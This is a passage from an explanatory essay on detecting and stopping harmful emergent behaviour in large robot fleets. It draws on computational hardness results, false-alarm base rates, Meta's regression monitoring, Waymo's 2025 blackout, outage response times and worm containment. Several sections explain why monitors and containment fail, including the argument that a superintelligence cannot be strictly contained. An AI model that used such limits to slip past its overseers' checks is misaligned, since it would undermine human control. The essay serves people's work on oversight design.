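Some harmful conditions are combinations, such as "robot 12 is waiting for robot 40, and either robot 7 or robot 9 has the only free charger". The server has to work out from the logs whether the whole combination could have held at one moment. Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, proved that this task is NP-complete in general. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds answers quickly in every case.

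For example, suppose a logic puzzle has 40 statements, each true or false, and a long formula that connects them. Each node holds the value of one statement, which changes from false to true at some point during the day. If the nodes exchange no messages and their clocks are unreliable, the server can't determine the order of the changes, so any of the 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, might have occurred at some moment. To learn whether the formula could have been true, the server has to solve the puzzle.

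Tekken Valapil and colleagues extended the result to nodes with loosely synchronised clocks. No monitoring software can accurately detect arbitrary conditions in reasonable time without disturbing the nodes, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. Kashyap and Garg (2005) found that it is hard in general even to tell whether a condition belongs to a class that software can check quickly.

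Those classes are large, though. "Every robot in this depot has a flat battery" is easy to check, because each part of the condition concerns one robot. If robot 17's battery was not yet flat in one log entry, no combination including that entry can satisfy the condition, so the software moves on to robot 17's next entry and never has to go back. Chase and Garg call such conditions linear and give an efficient method for checking them. Lasting conditions are also easy to check, and so are many limits on totals, such as "more than five thousand robots are at chargers". The proof of hardness also relies on every node changing its value within the margin of clock error, which is less likely with good clocks.

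So NP-completeness would probably not stop an operator from checking the logs for a few specific problems. It is a bigger obstacle if the server collects everything and searches the logs for any bad combination.

### Twenty-four bad records in 24 million

When harmful behaviour is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection software is accurate. Suppose the server condenses each robot's minute-by-minute entries into one record an hour, so that a million robots produce 24 million records a day, and 24 of those records come from robots involved in something harmful. If the software flags 99% of the harmful records and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 24 correct alarms and 24,000 false ones each day.

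Suppose 24 of 24 million log records are bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad records but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches nearly all 24 bad records and raises about 24,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. This happens because the base rate, the share of all records that are bad, is only one in a million. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the proportion of real alarms. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to cut false alarms a thousandfold, to about one per million harmless records.

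Axelsson made this argument about a small office network with a million records and two attempted intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten records. Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how well such systems perform. Based on studies of power stations and paper mills, he expected most operators to lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

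Axelsson also thought the problem would get worse, because faster computers produce more records while intrusions do not increase at the same rate. The same applies to a growing fleet in which nearly every robot behaves well.

The base-rate argument treats each robot's hourly record as a separate case, so it is much weaker against a search for emergent behaviour, which involves many robots at once, than against a search for single misbehaving machines. If the fleet works in 300 cities and the software checks each city once an hour, it makes 7,200 checks a day. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that is about seven false alarms a day, which one person could investigate. However, it is unclear whether software could assess a whole city that accurately, and a problem confined to one street might disappear in the city's total.

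### What averages can reveal

Pooling can also uncover changes too small to see in any one robot. Suppose processor load differs from robot to robot with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A hidden mining program that adds 3 points to one robot's load would go unnoticed. But the standard error of an average, which measures how much it varies by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of robots. For a million independent robots, that is 0.01 points. If the mining program runs on every robot, the average rises by 3 points, or 300 standard errors. Even a rise of 0.05 points, or 5 standard errors, would stand out.

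Averaging is the strongest argument that a crude resource log can be useful, and it favours the central server because no robot could compute the average alone. But the calculation assumes that the robots are independent. If every pair of robots has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ], where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of robots. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error rises from 0.01 to about 1 percentage point. The million robots then provide about as much information as a hundred independent ones, and adding another million would barely reduce the error.

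Robots in a real fleet will certainly be correlated, because they have the same hot afternoons, public holidays and software updates, and they all charge at night. The behaviour the operator is trying to find is an interaction between robots, which also tends to correlate them.

A server could instead treat unusually large swings in the fleet's average resource use as a warning. When the routers at Berkeley synchronized, the total number of messages per hour hardly changed, but the messages arrived in bursts. In the fleet, a correlation of 0.01 between robots makes the average swing a hundred times as widely as it would if they were independent, even if its level stays the same. The server would still have to distinguish swings caused by an unwanted interaction from those caused by the weather.

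Comparison groups help with that. If the new booking rule runs in half the cities and the old one in the other half, a heatwave that covers the whole country affects both halves, and much of its effect cancels out. The split has to be between cities, because two groups of robots that share chargers would affect each other. But a comparison only works for a deliberate change that the operator could withhold from some cities, so it does not help with a behaviour that appears everywhere at once for no known reason.

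### How Meta finds small changes

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has the closest thing to a working version of this kind of monitoring. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that Meta has used for more than seven years to find regressions, which are changes that make software use more computing power for the same work. ServiceLab tests new software on a limited number of machines before release, and FBDetect monitors the millions of machines that serve the public.

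One of Meta's platforms, which runs on more than half a million machines, has about 800 performance regressions a year. The median regression raises processor use by 0.048%. About a tenth raise it by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together those would have wasted around 4,000 servers if left unfixed.

FBDetect finds small increases in processor use by regularly sampling which subroutine, or small section of a program, each machine is running, rather than by watching total use. If a subroutine appears in 8 samples out of 100, it accounts for 8% of the processor time. An increase of 0.005% in a service's total use is almost impossible to detect. But if it comes from a subroutine that normally accounts for 0.1% of the total, that subroutine's own use has risen by 5%, which is far easier to detect.

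Most of the remaining work is filtering out false alarms. Wang and colleagues report that standard methods for detecting sudden changes in a series of measurements would have a false positive rate of 99.7% in Meta's environment. The usual causes are temporary disturbances such as server failures, maintenance, load spikes and the gradual rollout of new software. Programmers also cause false alarms when they move code from one subroutine to another, which accounts for 34% of the regressions that appear in individual subroutines. FBDetect analyses the code to filter out these cases, and checks whether other anomalies go away by themselves.

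Meta (2026) reports that its FBDetect system catches thousands of regressions a week and that AI agents have cut hours of manual investigation to minutes. Engineers can evidently detect small shifts despite correlated noise if they put enough effort into understanding the noise.

It's less clear how much of this would carry over to stopping harmful behaviour in a fleet of robots. FBDetect needs hours of data. On the large platform, its setting for regressions of 3% runs every half hour on three hours of recent data, and its setting for 0.005% runs every two hours on four hours of data and a further six-hour window. That delay is acceptable for a wasteful subroutine, but the charger queue formed within an hour. The filter for passing disturbances is also risky in a fleet, since it could discard harmful behaviour that ends by itself, such as a burst of honking or a jammed street.

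Some of Meta's regressions do not appear in the obvious measurements. Regressions in machine-learning training usually don't show up as higher processor use in the sections of code that users write, so Meta's engineers had to develop other measures. A change can also make a program send many more requests to a database without changing the program's own resource use, so ServiceLab counts those requests. A fleet operator could similarly log how many booking requests each robot sends to the chargers, as well as the robot's own processor use.

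ServiceLab has the same weakness as a trial with only a few routers. Wang and colleagues write that testing before release cannot fully reproduce the scale and complexity of the live system, so some faulty changes get through.

### Predicting harm from a program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no checker can determine for every program whether it is harmful. If they are right, an operator cannot avoid statistics by checking every program before any robot runs it. Their proof builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Any such tester would be wrong about a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of the tester's prediction.

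Suppose a perfect harm checker existed, one that always finishes and always gives the right answer. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, harms someone. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether T stops. Doing this for every T and I is impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

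For example, a robot's program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and drive the robot into a canal if it finds one. To determine whether this program is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that strict containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible because such a machine could run any program. Their proof doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence, so it applies equally to an idealised laptop with unlimited memory. People use laptops without proving every program safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this for ordinary software, but doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only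 arbitrary programs.

A fleet operator has two good replies. The first is that a checker can be useful even if it rejects some harmless programs. It could spend ten minutes looking for a proof that a program is safe and reject the program if it finds none. Such a checker always finishes, and as long as its proofs are sound, it never approves a harmful program. Turing's result guarantees that it will reject some harmless programs, but not that anyone would want to run them. A system that watches robots in operation can likewise stop them whenever it can't confirm that their behaviour is safe, though frequent stops cause problems of their own.

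The operator can also restrict what the robots run. Engineers already prove properties of programs from limited classes, and Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example. They think this would not help with a superintelligence, which would need unrestricted programming languages and information about the whole world to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. A booking program for delivery robots needs neither, so it could be written in a restricted language in which every calculation must end after a fixed number of steps, and the halting problem would not arise.

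Neither reply makes it easy to check for emergent behaviour. Each robot's booking program could pass inspection and the charger queue would still form. The checker would have to treat the whole fleet as a single program, with the streets and the weather as its input, and someone would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof. Restrictions are useful even without a complete proof. For example, if the firmware rejects any charger booking made more than twenty minutes ahead, robots can't keep reserving earlier and earlier, whatever the booking program does.

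## How many devices human operators can supervise

Even when the logs clearly record a problem, people usually still have to watch the fleet for signs of trouble, answer nodes that ask for help, and decide whether to stop part or all of the network. Their attention fades during a long watch. The number of nodes one person can answer depends on how often the nodes ask and how long each answer takes. To decide well whether to stop the network, people need to know whether a disturbance will grow or die out by itself.

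### Watching for rare events

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first systematic experiments on how well people keep up their attention on long watches. In his Clock Test, which imitated a radar display, a pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump that the subject had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later research, subjects who watched a simulated air-traffic display for two hours also took longer to notice changes as the session went on. That display changed ten times every half hour, whereas an emergent failure in a robot fleet might appear once in several months.

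Software can watch the devices and call a person only when it finds something, but most alarms about rare behaviour are false, so staff may get used to dismissing them. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, which can lead them to overlook problems the aid has not flagged or follow its advice when it is wrong. In simulated flight tasks, people with a reliable but imperfect monitoring aid have missed events that people without one caught.

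Having a person monitor the devices therefore guarantees little control over them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines how people work with robot swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, and whether they can contest and override the machine's proposals.

### Fan-out

Most people who support Waymo's robotaxis do not watch them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance agents answer specific requests from a car with advice, which the car's software can use or reject. An agent then returns to a general pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

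The number of robots one person can serve is called fan-out. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) defines it as activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot. If a robot runs for twenty minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one person can serve twenty robots.

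Olsen and Wood tested the equation with groups of eight people, who raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each person had 18 robots. With simple robots that stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 active. With robots that could plan a short path round obstacles, the average rose to 5.1, and in a less cluttered maze to 9.1. Changes unrelated to the robots' intelligence also mattered. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll reduced the average for the planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. Tripling the speed of the simple robots reduced it from 2.5 to 0.9, so a person could not keep even one robot active all the time.

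These robots never crashed. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly because the operator spends much of it thinking. They also suspected that it grows with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose which robot needs help next and remember what it was doing. Fan-out is better treated as an upper limit than a staffing target. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity.

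### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop driverless vehicles how they use remote assistants. Waymo replied that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on figures that Waymo has not published. It told Markey only that an average request takes "a matter of seconds" from start to finish. If each answer took an agent 30 seconds, the agents could keep up as long as the average car needed a human answer no more than once every 21 minutes. Cars may need answers less often than that, because Waymo wrote that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

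Outsiders cannot check this, however. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, and Waymo classed the figure as a trade secret.

The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubted this because federal investigators had found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Remote staff are also supposed to catch the vehicle's mistakes, but automation bias could make them rely on it too much. At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, remote agents can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes, and an agent who has approved hundreds of good proposals may not check the next one carefully.

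### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights in the affected area went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages.

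Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began sending cars back to its depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

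Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo added that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, of which SFCTA counts at least 63, someone had to fetch the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two.

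The city's account concentrates on those who were stuck behind the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency management departments, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them hindered the fire department:

- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters who arrived at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way for other units.
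- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire engine or other unit on its way to a building fire reported at 5:32 pm. A dispatcher who called the company for help was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The backlog of cars had also created a queue of people trying to report them. SFMTA describes a similar failure on 8 June 2025, when five calls over 38 minutes got no effective response and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

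Accounts differ on how much harm the cars did and what led to the suspension. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars moved by first responders, while the city documented at least four such incidents and believes city staff were too busy to record them all. Waymo said publicly that it paused service as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. Both accounts of the suspension may be true, since neither gives the time of the call.

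Waymo's figures are more precise, but Waymo chose which ones to release. At a regulatory conference on 9 January, it declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the totals three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still would not say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city acknowledges that it cannot easily use its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

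According to the city, reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. This may be partly because residents reported cars that had already been stuck for some time. But the timing matters for containment because suspending rides does not remove cars from the road. A car on its way to a depot may have to cross several more dark intersections, each of which could prompt another request.

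### Why the queue grew

A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can form. All its numbers are invented except the 70 agents. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can clear 140 a minute. During a blackout, 1,500 cars each drive for five minutes, reach a dark traffic light they cannot handle alone, and wait for an answer.

The agents release 140 cars a minute, and each car drives for five minutes, so 700 cars are moving at any time. The other 800 are stopped, for an average of 5.7 minutes each. Fan-out gives the same result, because five minutes of activity divided by half a minute of interaction is ten cars per agent, or 700 for the whole team. Once all the agents are busy, each car added to the area increases the number of stopped cars by one.

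The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Cars in the area | Stopped, at 30 seconds a request | Average stop | Stopped, at 60 seconds a request | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55 | 30 seconds | 250 | 3.6 minutes |
| 829 | 129 | 55 seconds | 479 | 6.8 minutes |
| 1,500 | 800 | 5.7 minutes | 1,150 | 16.4 minutes |

With the actual 829 cars and each request taking 30 seconds, the average stop would last less than a minute. The 1,593 stops of at least two minutes suggest that conditions were worse at the peak. Requests may have taken longer or come more often, or fewer agents may have been free. The agents serve every city where Waymo operates, and each can take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle.

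On an ordinary day, the same team would seem to have more staff than it needs. Suppose 3,000 cars each need a human answer once an hour, at unrelated times. The agents then receive an average of 50 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 7. They can handle 140 a minute, almost 13 standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would practically never overload them. A manager who studied a year of such days might well conclude that half the staff would be enough. But when the lights fail, 829 cars that each ask every five minutes produce about 150 requests a minute on their own, which is more than the full team can handle.

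Correlation between requests for help matters here, as it did for the fleet's average processor load. The fan-out formula quoted in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) is stated as an upper bound for independent vehicles of the same type, but a blackout makes the cars' requests correlated. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes the average demand on an operator's attention from simultaneous demands, which cause bottlenecks. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected trips to make sure it has enough staff. Such forecasts work well for predictable demand, such as on a busy Friday evening, but not for a sudden surge caused by a substation fire.

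A fleet operator can add agents or reduce the number of requests. In the model, 1,500 cars would need about 136 agents to avoid a queue, nearly twice as many as were on duty. Halving the number of requests per car would have almost the same effect without extra staff. Waymo says it can add agents when demand rises, but at the March hearing it could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Its main technical remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they request fewer confirmations when crossing intersections where the traffic lights are out.

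That update deals with one cause of simultaneous requests. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how holiday gridlock in July 2026 left Waymo cars idling until their batteries were empty, and they blocked traffic for hours. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, which needs a tow truck.

### When to step in

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. The model supports suspending service early, because with 700 cars in the area there is no queue to clear, whereas with 1,500 the operator has to deal with 800 stopped cars before it can send them home.

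But early intervention can make a group of robots behave worse. Swarm researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" to mean that a swarm sometimes does better if its operator waits before giving another command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets. When a person ordered a new direction, each robot misjudged it slightly, and the robots needed time to correct these errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with that of their neighbours. Another order before they had finished brought the errors back and tended to break up the swarm.

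In one condition, Walker and colleagues delayed messages by ten seconds each way. People then gave about 18 commands instead of 28, because they waited to see what each one did, and the swarm held together better. But the waiting also meant they found fewer targets, an average of 16.7 instead of 19.9. A display that predicted the robots' future positions raised the average to 18.9, and the swarm stayed just as cohesive.

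*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. It also noted that people have a limited ability to judge that moment. In the follow-up, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), however, people learned to come close to the best timing, and displays that showed how close the robots were to agreement could help them.

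These results concern steering and do not show that a stop order can come too early, because a robot that has switched off its motors has no direction to correct. They apply more directly to the partial measures an operator would probably try first, such as sending half the robots in the charger queue to another district. If the robots there respond by booking earlier, and the operator redirects robots again ten minutes later, the interventions could keep the crowd moving from place to place.

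A retry storm calls for the opposite approach. At first, a surge that will clear by itself looks the same as one that will keep the server overloaded. An operator who waits to be certain will sometimes act too late, but acting at once on every surge would stop many that would have ended anyway. Waymo's cars coped with dark signals for about five hours before the backlog formed, so suspending them at noon would have looked like an overreaction to almost everyone.

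### Automatic limits

An operator could reply that software should make these decisions, since it does not get bored and can act in seconds. Some companies already do this to some extent. Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that if a truck's request went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

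A limit on the whole fleet would have worked well in the blackout. In the model, a server that stopped sending cars into the area once all 70 agents were busy would hold the number of cars there at about 770, with hardly any queue. The server would need only the length of the queue, which any operator can measure, and not the reason for the cars' requests.

Limits inside each car are more difficult. The cars in San Francisco already had such a limit. A car that was uncertain how to proceed stopped and sent a request to an agent before it entered the intersection. This rule is sensible for one car when an agent is ready to answer, but when hundreds of cars followed it at once, the stopped cars blocked the streets.

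Relaxing the rule makes safety depend more on the car's decisions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over how they handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan does not connect the recall with the blackout update. But police directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections during the blackout, so a car that crosses more decisively has to be good at recognising an officer's signals.

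Automatic limits also require people to make decisions, probably months in advance and without knowing what the next emergency will be. They have to choose how long a queue may grow, which cars the limit applies to and when it ends. A low limit will interrupt service on many evenings when there is no danger, and managers will be tempted to raise it after each interruption.

San Francisco's fire and emergency departments recommended sending their "avoid the area" notices automatically to Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away from a fire without anyone having to wait on hold. Waymo would not commit to this at the March hearing. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

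Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. On the day of the blackout, it would probably have gone off around 5 pm, 55 minutes before the suspension. The time saved would have depended on how quickly the person who received the alert was willing to take the cars off the road.

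## How fast a stop must come

In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides, but this was only part of Waymo's reaction time. Reaction time has five parts. Reporting is the wait until a log reaches the server, which can last up to a minute in the robot fleet. Recognition lasts until a program or a person identifies the trouble, and decision lasts until someone orders a stop. Delivery is the time the order takes to reach the nodes. Effect is the time a node needs to obey, which for a robot on a busy pavement includes finding somewhere to park.

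### Where the minutes go

On 5 December 2025, a faulty setting spread within a minute across the whole network of Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic for many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Automated alerts went off after three minutes. Staff reversed the setting after 24 minutes, and the reversal took one more minute to spread.

Engineers took far longer to recognise what was wrong in an outage on 18 November, which Cloudflare (2025) describes in a separate account. A program rebuilt a settings file every five minutes, but only some parts of the database behind it produced bad copies, so at first the network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, and more so because the company's status page, which runs on other equipment, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test had detected the fault within three minutes, but engineers needed about two more hours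 to identify the file as the trigger.

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, quotes Google's timings for its June 2025 outage. The off switch was ready to send after about 25 minutes and took another 15 to install. Based on the times in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), all regions but one then took up to 80 more minutes to recover.

| Outage | First alert or response | Recognition and decision | Delivery | Further recovery |
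|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June 2025 | Within 2 minutes | About 23 minutes | About 15 minutes | Up to 80 minutes, longer in one region |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 minute | None |

In each case, most of the delay before the remedy went out was human. Some of it came from trouble reaching the necessary tools rather than from understanding the fault. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security checks kept staff from the tools they needed, and some of those tools depended on the network that had failed. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had since built backup routes into 18 key services and rehearsed their use with more than 200 staff.

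A robot fleet would probably do worse on delivery and effect, because its nodes move about on mobile networks.

### Staged rollouts

Cloudflare's remedy took only minutes to deliver because the company sent it everywhere at once. Operators usually send software updates much more slowly, and they do so deliberately. In a staged rollout, the operator installs a new version on a few nodes, checks that they still work, and then moves on to larger groups. Cloudflare tries new software on its employees' traffic first and then on growing shares of its customers, and the system automatically reverses the release if measurements show a problem. A bad update then harms only a few nodes, unlike the one the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024.

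Replacing a whole fleet's firmware through Amazon's device-management service is far too slow for an emergency. AWS's *IoTJobExecutionsRolloutConfig*, a reference page for the service, gives a maximum rate of 1,000 devices notified per minute. At that rate, notifying a million robots would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A sample configuration from AWS starts at 50 devices a minute and doubles the rate after the first 1,000. If the rate keeps doubling with every further 1,000, notifying the first 5,000 robots takes about 39 minutes. An operator can send a plain stop command by a faster route.

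A faster route has its own dangers. Cloudflare's settings reach 90% of its servers within seconds, and both of its outages began with a change sent that way. In December, staff used a kill switch built for disabling faulty rules to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used it before and followed the procedure, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule. Doing so triggered an old bug, which caused errors for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The company now sends out most settings changes in stages too, which makes them slower.

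An operator can avoid part of this trade-off by installing the "park and wait" code in advance, a few thousand robots at a time over several weeks, so that it only has to send a short signal when a stop is needed. But it also has to run the code beforehand, since installing it may not expose a fault. Google released its faulty program region by region without trouble, because nobody made the kind of policy change that would trigger the fault until the program was running everywhere (report quoted in Willison, 2025). The fleet operator would therefore have to park a few hundred robots now and then, on days when nothing is wrong. Even these tests would not show what happens when a million robots park at once.

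### How far a behaviour spreads in the meantime

Whether 25 minutes or three hours is fast enough depends on how quickly the behaviour grows. If it passes from node to node, the simplest model is the logistic equation:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here t is time, i is the fraction of nodes affected at time t, and di/dt is the rate at which that fraction grows. The contact rate, β, is the average number of other nodes that one affected node reaches per unit of time. The factor 1 − i, the fraction not yet affected, slows the growth later on, when most of the nodes reached already have the behaviour.

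If i₀ is the fraction affected when the operator notices, at t = 0, the solution is

i/(1 − i) = i₀/(1 − i₀) × e^(βt)

where e is about 2.718. The ratio of affected to unaffected nodes therefore doubles every (ln 2)/β, where ln 2 is about 0.69. While few nodes are affected, their number doubles in almost exactly the same time.

Suppose the operator notices the behaviour at 1,000 of a million nodes, and the stop takes effect an hour later. If the ratio of affected to unaffected nodes doubles every ten minutes, it rises from 1:999 to 64:999 in that hour, and the behaviour reaches about 6% of the network. If the ratio doubles every 8.5 seconds, the behaviour passes 99% of the network in under two and a half minutes and reaches every node before the stop takes effect.

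The operator has 3.3 doubling times to stop the behaviour before it spreads beyond 1% of the network, which is 33 minutes in the slow case and 28 seconds in the fast one. Detecting it at 100 nodes instead of 1,000 adds only another 3.3 doubling times, or about half an hour in the slow case and half a minute in the fast one.

The equation assumes that any node can meet any other. Robots that copy only their neighbours would spread a behaviour more slowly, outwards from the edge of a cluster. A heatwave could set off charger queues in forty cities at once without any contact between them, so the equation would underestimate how widespread the behaviour was at the start. The equation also describes an average outbreak. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but one run in twenty exceeded 80%. They judged containment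 by the bad runs, since a system designed for the average would fail regularly.

### What computer worms required

*Internet Quarantine*, a study of worm containment, is still the clearest attempt to quantify how fast a defence must react. It simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines spread across the internet's 2³² possible addresses, with each infected machine probing ten random addresses a second. A defence succeeded if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

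Moore and colleagues compared two defences against a worm. Under address blocking, every other machine ignores an infected machine once the reaction time has passed since that machine's infection. Under content filtering, every machine receives a description of the worm once the reaction time has passed since the first infection, and then refuses the worm from any sender. Address blocking worked with a reaction time under 20 minutes, and content filtering with one under two hours.

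The 20 minutes follow from the contact rate. A random probe hits a vulnerable machine with probability 360,000/2³², so at ten probes a second an infected machine takes about 20 minutes, on average, to find its next victim. The outbreak dies out if the other machines block each infected machine before then, because it infects fewer than one machine on average, but sustains itself if they are a little later. Content filtering allows more time because a single description is enough to block every copy.

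Switching off each robot in a fleet as the server identifies it corresponds to address blocking. An order that every robot obeys, such as "refuse bookings more than twenty minutes ahead" or "park", corresponds to content filtering. The operator of a single fleet can issue such an order, which is a large advantage if the managers are willing to use it.

Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 probes a second, holding infection to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes by address blocking or 18 minutes by content filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to act within two minutes. The 10% limit for the 18-minute figure is probably right, although the paper later gives it as 1%. Slides from CAIDA, the research group where Moore worked, give three hours for 10% at ten probes a second, and a worm ten times as fast should leave a tenth of that time, or 18 minutes.

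All these figures assume that every machine takes part. When only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. Even so, a worm making 100 probes a second infected at least 18% of machines, however fast the filters reacted.

Just before the study appeared, a real worm, Slammer, showed that such speeds were possible. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore and five others, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code-Red worm. Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

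*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Conditions for the defence were nearly ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that little else on the internet needed, so blocking it did hardly any harm. Many sites installed filters within an hour, which reduced congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The worm's own traffic did slow its spread, having filled much of the available bandwidth after about three minutes.

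The Slammer worm, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, was an attack, but an emergent behaviour could spread as quickly if robots or software agents passed it on in messages. A behaviour that depends on robots driving to chargers could not double that fast.

### Steering needs more information than stopping

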